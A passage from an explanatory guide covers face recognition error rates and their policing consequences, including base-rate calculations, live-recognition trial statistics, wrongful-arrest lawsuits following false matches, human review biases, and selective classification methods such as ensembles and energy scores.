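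Enrolled people also differ in how often strangers resemble them. Yao, Nazarovs and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Conditioned Score Fusion for Open-Set Person Re-Identification*, explain that some enrolled identities systematically draw high scores from non-matching images, so a shared threshold produces too many false matches for them. Their remedy measures each score against the highest scores that other people in the gallery get for the same identity:

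$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - m}{d}$$

Here m is the mean of those highest non-matching scores and d is their standard deviation. Suppose d is 0.05 for two enrolled men, but m is 0.40 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A probe that scores 0.50 against the first man and 0.40 against the second gets adjusted scores of 2 and 3, so the second man becomes the better candidate. Yao and colleagues tested systems that combined faces with body shape or gait, on collections of 54 to 151 people, so the size of the benefit in a police gallery is unknown.

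The formula can also underestimate the risk. A false match rate measured on random pairs includes many easy comparisons, such as an old man with a young woman. Strangers of the same sex, age and origin are much easier to confuse. A gallery may contain a high proportion of people who resemble the probe in these ways, and it may also contain a relative.

### How many of the people searched for are enrolled

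An investigator who gets a match also needs to know how often such searches concern someone in the gallery. If π is the share of searches for which the person is enrolled, the chance that a returned match is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNIR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNIR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPIR}}$$

This formula assumes that a search for an enrolled person returns either that person or nothing. In practice, the search might also return a lookalike. The table applies the formula to 1,000 searches, with FPIR and FNIR both at 10%.

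| Share of people enrolled | Right matches | False matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The software, threshold and error rates are the same in every row of the table. A search for repeat burglars in a gallery of arrest photographs may be near the top, while a search for a first-time fraudster in the same gallery may be near the bottom. Usually nobody knows the true share of searches in which the offender is enrolled, because nobody can tell whether the offender in an unsolved case was in the gallery.

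A lower FPIR helps most when few of the people are enrolled. If it falls from 10% to 1% and the FNIR stays the same, the chance that a match is right rises from 32% to 83% in the third row, but only from 90% to 99% in the second.

### False alerts in Western Australia

Live face recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a police list, and almost none of them are on it. Police in Western Australia tested this from marked vehicles between 22 June and 31 October 2026, in 100 deployments at 43 locations. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports final totals of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts (nine of them incorrect) and 122 arrests. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the force's figures for the first three months.

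| Period | Wrong alerts | Share of faces scanned | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 8 | 0.0009% of 905,117 | 3.8% of 209 |
| Whole trial | 9 | 0.00065% of 1,380,882 | 3.1% of 292 |

The force published false alerts as a share of faces scanned. That figure estimates a passer-by's risk of a false alert during one scan. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which is more than 4,000 times as high. That share is uncertain because it is based on only nine errors, and the data are consistent with a long-run rate from about 1.4% to 5.8%.

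Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the trial's 0.00065% a false match rate, but it is closer to a false positive identification rate (FPIR), because each scan is compared with everyone on the list. If the list held 4,000 people, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and the false match rate was roughly one in 600 million per comparison.

Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, proposed a different denominator for the error rate, the 122 people arrested. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports his argument that the rate will be known only after they have been to court, and that it would be 50% if half were not convicted. That figure would not measure how often the software misidentifies people, because a court may acquit someone whom the software identified correctly, for reasons unrelated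 to the face match.

The share of alerts that are wrong also depends on who is scanned. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one for every 14,900 faces. Elsewhere it raised one for every 4,200. If false alerts were equally likely per face everywhere, one or two of the show's 15 alerts would have been false, or about 10%, compared with less than 3% elsewhere. The police do not say how many were actually false.

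About one scan in 4,900 led to a correct alert, so the trial could only work with a very low FPIR. At an FPIR of 0.1%, which would be excellent for many other purposes, the same crowd would have produced about 1,400 false alerts and 283 correct ones. The force used what it calls a conservative threshold and had officers check each alert before acting. According to Infobae, the police commissioner said officers questioned the nine people but arrested none. The published results do not include an FNIR because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without an alert.

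An accuracy figure can be even less informative. Police in Essex, England, made 383,356 scans, which produced 61 alerts, one of them wrong. Biometric Update reports this as an accuracy of 99.9997%, but nearly all the results counted as correct were scans that raised no alert. A system that never raised an alert would have missed all 60 people who were correctly identified, and its accuracy by the same calculation would still have been 99.98%.

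Low false alert rates are also fairly new. When South Wales Police first used live face recognition in 2017, at a football final, 2,554 of the 2,632 alerts (97%) were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time*. By 2022 the number of wrong alerts had fallen to zero.

### Differences by sex, age and origin

One threshold can produce different false match rates for different groups. Suppose the rate is one in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another, and police search a gallery of 10,000 people from the same group as the probe. The FPIR is about 1% for the first group and 9.5% for the second. If 5% of the people searched for are enrolled and the FNIR is 10%, a match is correct 83% of the time for the first group but only 33% of the time for the second.

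In 2019, NIST reported that the false match rates of many algorithms varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rates were generally highest for people of African and East Asian origin. They were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training images contribute to the differences. Some of the most accurate algorithms for one-to-many search had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

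The algorithms have changed since these results were produced. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that performance still varies with the algorithm, the test conditions and the demographic group in NIST's continuing one-to-many tests. A police force therefore needs results for its own algorithm at the threshold it uses.

NIST's tests are the main public source of such results. According to Knott and colleagues, the agency uses six large collections of photographs from sources such as visas, border crossings and arrests, and publishes new results every few months. It keeps the images secret so that vendors cannot train on them. But it tests only the software that vendors submit, not online services.

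Knott and colleagues measured that gap in their own test of five services. Amazon Rekognition and Verigram were among the most accurate, but both had markedly higher error rates for Asian women among the celebrities. That group contained only ten women, and the pattern was different among the athletes, so the researchers caution that the differences may come mainly from the photographs chosen for the test.

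A strict threshold can reduce false matches in every group. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested software from the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's report on Wales. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, false positives increased and performance differed slightly between groups. At 0.6 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant bias. South Wales Police set their threshold at 0.64.

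Finding no significant difference between groups is not strong evidence that their error rates are equal, because a test may produce too few errors to reveal a difference.

BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that more than three million scans by London's Metropolitan Police produced ten false alerts, eight of which involved black people. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were black, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but if a fifth were black, it would do so less than 0.01% of the time. The watchlist also matters, because a black passer-by has more possible lookalikes on a list with many black people.

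The Western Australia Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) also notes lower reported accuracy for children under fourteen and for people whose reference photographs are several years old. According to the assessment, the resulting errors are likely to be mainly missed identifications, with false alerts expected only at exceptionally low thresholds.

### Ranked lists always contain a lookalike

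Many investigative searches apply no threshold, so they always return a first-ranked candidate. If the person is not enrolled, that candidate is wrong, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is effectively 100%.

When the person in the probe image is not in the gallery, a larger gallery makes the top candidate more convincing, because the closest of a million strangers typically resembles the probe more than the closest of 100. A strong resemblance is therefore expected in a large gallery even without a true match.

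In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) say they know of no standard method for deciding whether the person in a probe image is enrolled in the gallery. They warn that some systems in use may return the first-ranked candidate without checking this. A threshold on the match score could serve as a check, but the right value depends on image quality. In their experiments, the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error was between 0.46 and 0.52 for clear photographs and between 0.30 and 0.33 for the most degraded ones.

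### Predicting enrolment from other photographs of the candidate

A gallery often holds several photographs of the same person, and their ranks can help show whether the top candidate is the right person. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, reasoned that a stranger may rank first because one photograph happens to share an expression, a beard or the lighting with the probe. The stranger's other photographs lack that similarity and should rank much lower. If the candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top.

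They tested this on an existing collection of arrest-style photographs, enrolling four older images of each person. They searched for each person twice, once with that person's images in the gallery and once without them. After each search, they recorded the ranks of the top candidate's other three images. They then trained a small neural network to predict from these ranks whether the person searched for was enrolled.

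The table shows the share of correct predictions for African-American men, the group for which the researchers compared methods. CAFace, the best image-merging method, combines a person's enrolled photographs into one representation before comparing it with the probe.

| Probe | Score threshold | CAFace | Ranks of other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71.4% | 87.1% | 97.7% |
| Blurred | 72.5% | 92.8% | 97.4% |
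| Low resolution | 71.6% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated air turbulence | 71.6% | 92.0% | 97.5% |

The comparison understates how accurate a threshold can be. Bhatta and colleagues set theirs for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of one in 10,000. If that rate held in the test, nearly all the errors were rejections of enrolled people, and an accuracy of 71.4% means that the system rejected about 57% of the enrolled people it was tested on. A looser threshold would have raised overall accuracy, but the system would also have accepted more people who were not enrolled.

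The rank method depends on a good underlying face recogniser. With FaceNet, the older system described earlier, accuracy on low-resolution probes fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers also trained a separate network for each demographic group and each kind of image degradation, so a police force would have to choose the right one for every probe. The method also requires more than one enrolled photograph of a candidate.

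### Agreement between several networks

The 2026 study's method needs only one photograph of each enrolled person. Pangelinan and colleagues ran each search with ten versions of AdaFace, a face recognition network designed for low-quality images. The versions had the same structure and training data but different random starting values. The researchers counted the person in the search photograph as enrolled only if all ten versions ranked the same enrolled person first.

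They searched for 2,123 people in galleries of 2,500 to about 13,000 people, using clear, blurred and low-resolution probes. They compared unanimity with two thresholds. The fixed threshold, 0.495, came from clear photographs and never changed. The ideal threshold was set separately for each gallery and image quality so that the two error rates were equal, which no real system could do because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. These are the results for a gallery of about 13,000 people with two photographs each:

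| Probe | Method | Enrolled people accepted | Others wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Unanimity | 100% | 6.1% |
| | Fixed threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| | Ideal threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Low resolution (18 × 18 pixels) | Unanimity | 84.2% | 3.3% |
| | Fixed threshold | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ideal threshold | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| Very low resolution (14 × 14 pixels) | Unanimity | 33.0% | 1.6% |
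| | Fixed threshold | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| | Ideal threshold | 64.4% | 34.9% |

On the worst images, the fixed threshold rejected almost everyone. The ideal threshold accepted more enrolled people than unanimity did, but it also accepted about a third of the people who were not in the gallery. Across all the galleries, when an enrolled person passed the ideal threshold on these images, the name was right 66% to 84% of the time, compared with at least 97% for unanimity.

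On clear photographs, however, a simple score threshold was more reliable than agreement among ten versions of the network. The ten versions unanimously chose the wrong person in about 6% of searches for people who were not enrolled, 30 times the rate for the threshold. If only 5% of the people searched for are enrolled, a unanimous answer on a clear photograph is right about 46% of the time, and a match above the threshold is right about 96% of the time. With the same share enrolled, a unanimous answer on the worst images is right about 52% of the time, and a match above the ideal threshold is right at most 9% of the time. A system could require both unanimity and a high score on clear images, but the study did not test this.

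The unanimous errors occur because the ten versions of the network are so similar. In a gallery with one photograph per person, two versions chose the same wrong person in about 35% of searches for people who were not in the gallery. If each of the other nine versions had independently agreed with the first at that rate, all ten would have agreed in about 0.008% of searches. They agreed in 5.7%. Some people outside the gallery evidently have a lookalike inside it that every version ranks first. Networks with different designs or training data might disagree more often about such people, which Pangelinan and colleagues suggest testing.

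Their experiment included only black men and used artificially degraded photographs. Real surveillance images may combine blur with a turned head, poor light and a partly covered face. The galleries were also about a thousand times smaller than NIST's. Clearview AI, a company that sells face searches to police, reports a database of more than 70 billion images. The researchers expect that in a larger gallery, someone who is not enrolled would be more likely to have a lookalike that all the networks agree on, so unanimity might be less reliable.

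## How a false match becomes an arrest or a wrongly accepted identity

Police forces that use face recognition often tell officers to treat a match as a lead that needs further investigation. Under this rule, a false match should lead to an arrest only if the investigation fails to expose it. Several US lawsuits describe such investigations step by step, mostly from the plaintiffs' point of view.

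### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation on his legal team, sets out his case in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026).

Just before midnight on 2 November 2023, a girl under twelve told police that a man had repeatedly asked her to leave the restaurant with him. Cameras had filmed him. Dillon's lawyers believe that an officer used his phone to photograph the footage on a computer screen, and that police searched with these photographs instead of a copy of the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

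The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent the images to neighbouring agencies. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office emailed him the result of a face search, which O'Connell described in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates the search returned or how they scored. The sheriff's office had access to a Florida system that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the sergeant searched that system, a false match rate of one in a million would have produced nearly 40 false matches on average.

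O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had been on duty that night but too busy to follow the man's conversation with the girl. She had also told O'Connell that the man was a regular customer. Two days after the line-up, a search of licence-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's cars in the county on the day of the crime, the day before or the day after.

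The file then contains no entries for six months. O'Connell requested a warrant on 31 July 2024, a judge signed it the next day, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home in August. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

At each stage, police could have made a check that might have exposed the error:

| Stage | Possible check |
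|---|---|
| Surveillance image | Export the video, and look for clearer footage from the man's earlier visits |
| Face search | Ask for the other candidates and their scores, and have a second examiner compare the faces |
| Phone call | Look for Dillon's scar in the footage |
| Line-up | Show the photographs to the girl, who had spoken to the man |
| Records | Ask McDonald's for the payment details or account behind the man's order |
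| Warrant | Tell the judge about the plate search, Dillon's denial and the distance to his home |

The payment details could have identified the actual customer. The plate search was weaker evidence, because the cameras miss some cars and Dillon could have travelled in a different car. O'Connell made some checks, but according to the lawyers he left the results that favoured Dillon out of his warrant application.

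Arrest video obtained by News4JAX (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition*, 2026) shows officers taking Dillon into custody. The lawyers quote the "93% match" and the manager's statement from police documents that a court can check, but their claims about image quality and the contents of the sergeant's email are partly inference. When the lawyers filed the amended complaint in July 2026, no court had decided whether the officers violated Dillon's rights.

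Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment on their lawyer's advice, and the sheriff's office did not respond, according to Jacksonville Today (2026). A year earlier, Sheriff T.K. Waters had discussed the case with a local television station. He said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered him a face match alone as probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, an article about another arrest by the same sheriff's office, quotes the remark.

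### Jalil Richardson and two witnesses

In April 2025, a Jacksonville man learned that a car he had bought in a grocery store parking lot was stolen. Detectives ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match. Two eyewitnesses, the buyer and his brother, also identified Richardson from photographs.

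Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The accounts differ on how much the face match mattered. The sheriff's office said face recognition was one tool among many and it was wrong to assume it had been the deciding factor. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause. According to AfroTech, Richardson's wife said an officer told her the 85% result was the reason for the charge. TheGrio (2026) reports that investigators also had information about a fake Georgia identity card the seller had used, but the only other investigative step Reason mentions is the line-up.

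### Why a witness may repeat the software's error

The prosecutors' position depends on the two witnesses adding evidence beyond the face match. Dillon's lawyers argue that a line-up built around a face match adds very little.

If the offender is not in the gallery, the top candidate is an innocent lookalike. Police place his photograph in a lineup with those of five "fillers", people they know to be innocent and have chosen for their resemblance to him. The lookalike usually resembles the offender more than the fillers do, because the search picked him from millions of photographs for that resemblance. A witness with a good memory may therefore pick him because he looks more like the offender than the other five do.

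Suppose a witness would pick the real offender 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 6% of the time. A pick then multiplies the odds that the suspect is the offender by ten. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness would pick 40% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The table shows the effect if the chance of guilt was 50% before the line-up and the witnesses choose independently.

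| Witnesses who pick the suspect | Chance of guilt, ordinary suspect | Chance of guilt, lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| One | 91% | 60% |
| Two | 99% | 69% |

Two witnesses who had discussed what they saw would add even less.

Police could make the line-up fairer by choosing fillers who resemble the face in the footage, but an officer is unlikely to find five faces as close as the one the software found. The other candidates from the same search might be close enough, but police could not use them because fillers must be known to be innocent and one of the candidates could be the offender.

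Evidence that does not depend on appearance avoids this problem. A time card or payment record can show that a suspect was somewhere else, even if he closely resembles the offender.

### Matches that pass between organisations

Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, was in jail from July to Christmas Eve 2025 over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. According to Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had run the face search, and a Fargo detective requested the warrant. Biometric Update reports in *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* that her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

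Fargo's police chief replied that prosecutors had found enough probable cause to file charges and that "the system isn't perfect". Prosecutors dismissed the case but can bring the charges again. In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million. She alleges that she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that no bank witness had identified her.

A bank gave police the match for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman. A letter from the ACLU (2026) quotes a memo in which a SunTrust bank investigator told a Maryland detective that a response to a fraud alert had suggested Williams as the suspect "using facial recognition software". The investigator wrote that a comparison of Williams's arrest photographs with the bank's footage had then identified her. Officers arrested her in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police.

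When a match passes through several people, the detective who acts on it may never see the other candidates or know the quality of the image. The detective may also mistake the bank's comparison for independent evidence, even though it used photographs of someone the software had already suggested.

A live alert leaves less time to check the match. In September 2023, a casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a "100% match" to a man it had banned. Police handcuffed him despite his protests, and he spent about 11 hours in custody, according to court filings described in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest for Crime*. He settled with the casino and is still suing the arresting officer and the city.

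### Fifteen known cases and no error rate

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face search results. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs.

The true number is almost certainly higher. Williams's arrest became public nearly five years after it happened, and a wrongly identified person who pleads guilty, or who has no time card or bank record to prove an alibi, may never be counted.

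Calculating an error rate also requires the total number of arrests that followed a face match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 such arrests but 0.1% of 15,000. In Florida alone, at least 196 agencies had access to the state's main face search system in 2022. Cases in which an officer checked a false match and dropped it rarely become public, so lawsuits are not enough to estimate how often police checks catch false matches.

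The known cases do not establish that high scores cause most wrongful arrests. Dillon's lawyers also cite Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville detectives arrested over a $50 drug sale in 2015. The software gave the match a low score, but an analyst still sent officers his photograph and criminal history as those of the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false. A low score does not prevent a wrongful arrest if officers treat even a weak candidate as the offender.

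### How people judge a suggested match

Officers often compare the two faces themselves before they accept a candidate. This is difficult when they do not know the person, even for professionals. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and officers with longer experience did no better, although some individuals were very accurate.

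A face search makes the comparison harder because the software has already selected lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates from a passport system. Students made errors on about half the lists, and so did passport officers who used the system every day. Highly trained facial examiners made errors on about 30%, which was 20 percentage points lower. Dillon's lawyers also give the 30% figure for examiners but cite no study.

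Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, can add to these errors. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some also saw a decision, "same" or "different", that supposedly came from a computer or another person, and it moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale.

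The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with or without the earlier decision, but seeing it changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. A reviewer who sees that the earlier decision was "same" will therefore tend to accept more true matches and more false ones.

The effect was equally strong whether the decision supposedly came from a computer or a person. A second examiner should therefore compare the faces without knowing the first examiner's answer. The experiment used labels instead of percentages, so it did not measure how much a figure such as "93%" would influence a detective.

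Trained examiners and software can do better together than either does alone. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 57 forensic facial examiners 20 difficult pairs of photographs and up to three months to judge them, in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*. They measured how often a randomly chosen matching pair received a higher rating than a non-matching pair:

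| Who or what judged the pairs | Median result |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Best algorithm | 0.96 |
| One examiner combined with the best algorithm | 1.00 |

The examiners rated the pairs without seeing the algorithm's scores, and the researchers combined the ratings and scores afterwards. An examiner's judgement could therefore correct the algorithm's errors. A detective who reads "93% match" before looking at the faces cannot judge them as independently.

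A perfect result on 20 pairs also does not prove that the combination never makes mistakes, and the lookalikes in a police search are a harder test. The detective who reviews them may not have an examiner's training or three months to compare the faces.

### The Osorio ruling in Kentucky

On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his wrongful-arrest lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who allegedly left the judgement entirely to face recognition software. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026), citing Reuters, reports the judge's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime.

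A false match can occur even with clear footage, which police lacked in Dillon's case. In August 2024, cameras at a bank in Florence filmed the unobstructed face of a man trying to cash a suspect cheque. Kilmer's software linked a still from the footage to the mugshot of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and to a Facebook profile under another name. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the ruling in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, describes images in the court file in which the two men share little beyond being black and having facial hair.

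Kilmer told the court issuing the warrant that he had used investigative tools, but did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody before he got bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing and claims qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that Osorio had cited no case declaring it unconstitutional to rely on face recognition alone. Meredith found that earlier rulings on unreliable evidence and reckless false statements were enough to clearly establish the right, and that any reasonable officer would have recognised the violation even without them. He compared unquestioning trust in face recognition to trust in a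 Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, though he accepted that the software was probably more reliable.

The ruling came before either side had gathered evidence through the court, so Meredith had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. He rejected Kilmer's request for an early judgment, gave him 14 days to answer a new version of the complaint and set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November. Kilmer could still get immunity if the evidence contradicts Osorio's account.

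Other federal courts do not have to follow the decision. It also does not settle harder cases such as Dillon's and Richardson's, where police had both a match and witnesses who picked the same person. A court would have to decide how much a line-up corroborates a match when the software chose the suspect because he resembled the offender.

### Accepting the wrong person and rejecting the right one

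Phones, banks and border gates use verification, where a false match lets a stranger use someone else's identity. The victim may be absent and unaware of the error. If a bank gives an impostor a loan in the victim's name, the victim may learn of it only when a demand for payment arrives. The bank's record of a successful face check may then make the victim's denial harder to believe.

Suppose 100,000 travellers a day use a set of border gates, and ten of them carry someone else's passport. If the gates have a false match rate of one in 1,000 and reject 5% of rightful travellers, they will turn away about 5,000 of them a day and accept an average of one impostor every 100 days. But impostors can look for passports of people who resemble them. If all ten do so and the gates accept 10% of such lookalikes, an average of one impostor will get through every day.

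Officers who check the rejected travellers would then see about 500 rightful travellers for every impostor. *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) found that people are more likely to miss a mismatched face when mismatches are rare. An officer who has cleared hundreds of rejected travellers may therefore also accept the impostor.

Most rightful travellers who are rejected at a gate only have to wait for an officer. Rejection is more serious when a person has no other way to prove their identity. Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after the company reported repeated mismatches in the photographs he took to log in. He brought a discrimination claim, which Uber settled with a payment in 2024. Uber said that automated face verification had not caused his temporary loss of access and that people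 reviewed its checks, and the settlement did not resolve that dispute.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes a randomised trial of stricter identity checks that covered 15 million recipients of subsidised food in Jharkhand, India. Requiring biometric authentication did not by itself reduce the diversion of food, and it cut benefits by 10% for recipients who had not previously registered an identity number. People whom a scanner wrongly rejects could lose food in the same way if the shop offers no alternative, although the 10% figure does not measure such rejections.

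The harm and the time needed to correct it differ between these settings:

| Error | Who bears the harm | When they may find out | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police act on a false match | The person arrested | At the arrest, or when police first call | Hours to months |
| A phone accepts a thief | The owner | When money or private data goes missing | Minutes to lock the phone, but the thief may keep copied data |
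| A bank accepts an impostor | The person impersonated, or the bank | When a bill or debt demand arrives | Possibly months of disputes |
| A border gate accepts an impostor | The public and the passport's owner | Possibly never | Depends on finding the person |
| A border gate rejects a rightful traveller | The traveller | Immediately | Usually minutes, if an officer is available |
| An employer or welfare agency rejects a rightful person | The worker or recipient | Immediately | Depends on the appeal process, with income lost meanwhile |

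A police error can cause lasting harm even after it is corrected. Dillon's mugshot stayed online long after prosecutors dropped the charges, and people in his community still approach him about the case. Lipps lost her home and her car while she was in jail.

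## Letting a classifier withhold its answer

Engineers can let a classifier abstain, so that doubtful cases go to a fallback or a person. This works only if the system can identify the doubtful cases, and the usual signal, the confidence score, misses confident errors. Researchers have therefore looked for better signals and for ways to guarantee an error rate.

### Coverage and selective risk

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier h paired with a scoring function g. For an input x and a threshold τ,

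$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. Engineers then make it abstain on the 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence scores, which withholds 150 wrong answers and 850 correct ones. The remaining 9,000 answers include 50 confident errors, so coverage is 90% and selective risk is 0.56%.

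Withholding 1,000 answers at random would have removed only about 20 errors, so the score is useful. A perfect score would have ranked all 200 errors last, so the system could have answered 98% of the images without a mistake. Raising the threshold does not necessarily close this gap, as the invented figures below show.

| Answers withheld | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
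| 0 | 100% | 200 | 2.00% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 50 | 0.56% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 35 | 0.44% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 20 | 0.40% |

Lowering coverage from 90% to 50% withholds 4,000 more answers but removes only 30 more errors. The last 20 errors have confidence scores as high as the most confident correct answers, so no practical threshold can remove them.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and perfect selection to five sources: ambiguous images, a network too limited for the task, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, too few test cases, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Rescaling methods such as temperature scaling rarely change the ranking, so they do little to close the gap. Methods that combine several networks or use more of the information inside one are more promising.

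Engineers also have to choose the threshold using a limited number of test images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks a threshold and gives a statistical upper limit on the selective risk. In the example, 50 errors in 9,000 answers give an upper limit of about 0.70% on the long-run error rate, at 95% confidence. A low target risk is harder to hit accurately because there are fewer errors to count. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) tested thresholds on new questions about pictures and found larger relative deviations from the target risk when the target was low.

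### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the softmax values of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. Suppose a camera records a pedestrian and one network gives "car" a score of 0.98, while four others give it 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The average is 0.43, so a system with a threshold of 0.9 rejects "car", which it would have accepted from the first network alone.

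Ensembles work best against errors that only one of their networks makes. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains that averaging the networks' scores suppresses these errors but also pulls the scores towards the middle of the range, which may worsen calibration. A classifier can therefore become better at withholding wrong answers while its calibration error rises.

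The main drawback is the extra computation. Five networks need about five times as much training and, unless they share layers, five times as much processing per image. The method also misses errors that all five networks make, as when ten versions of a face recogniser all returned the same wrong person.

*probly* (2026) benchmarked many uncertainty methods on tasks including rejecting likely errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The methods ranked differently on each task and no single one was best, but deep ensembles were consistently among the best.

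How a system measures confidence from its ensemble also matters. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compared confidence signals by the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, where a smaller area is better. The area was 0.045 for a measure of disagreement between the networks and 0.031 for the largest softmax value. One possible reason is that disagreement can be low even when every network is uncertain. If all five give "benign" a score of 0.55, their disagreement is zero, but the answer may well be wrong.

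### Energy and distance scores

An energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores, as a sign of familiarity. In the form where a higher value means a more familiar input, it is

$$S(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Suppose a classifier produces the logits 6, 2 and 1 for one image and 3, −1 and −2 for another. The highest softmax value is 0.976 for both, but their energy scores are 6.02 and 3.02. An unfamiliar object often produces weaker logits, so a system using the energy score could accept the first image and reject the second. Calculating the score takes almost no compute.

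An energy score misses any error with large logits. An image of a pedestrian that produces the logits 6, 2 and 1 gets the same score as an image of a car with those logits. The score can also rise for inputs far from the training data, when it should fall. Doubling the input in the earlier example raised the logits to 12, 4 and 2, which would raise the energy score to 12.0 and suggest a more familiar image.

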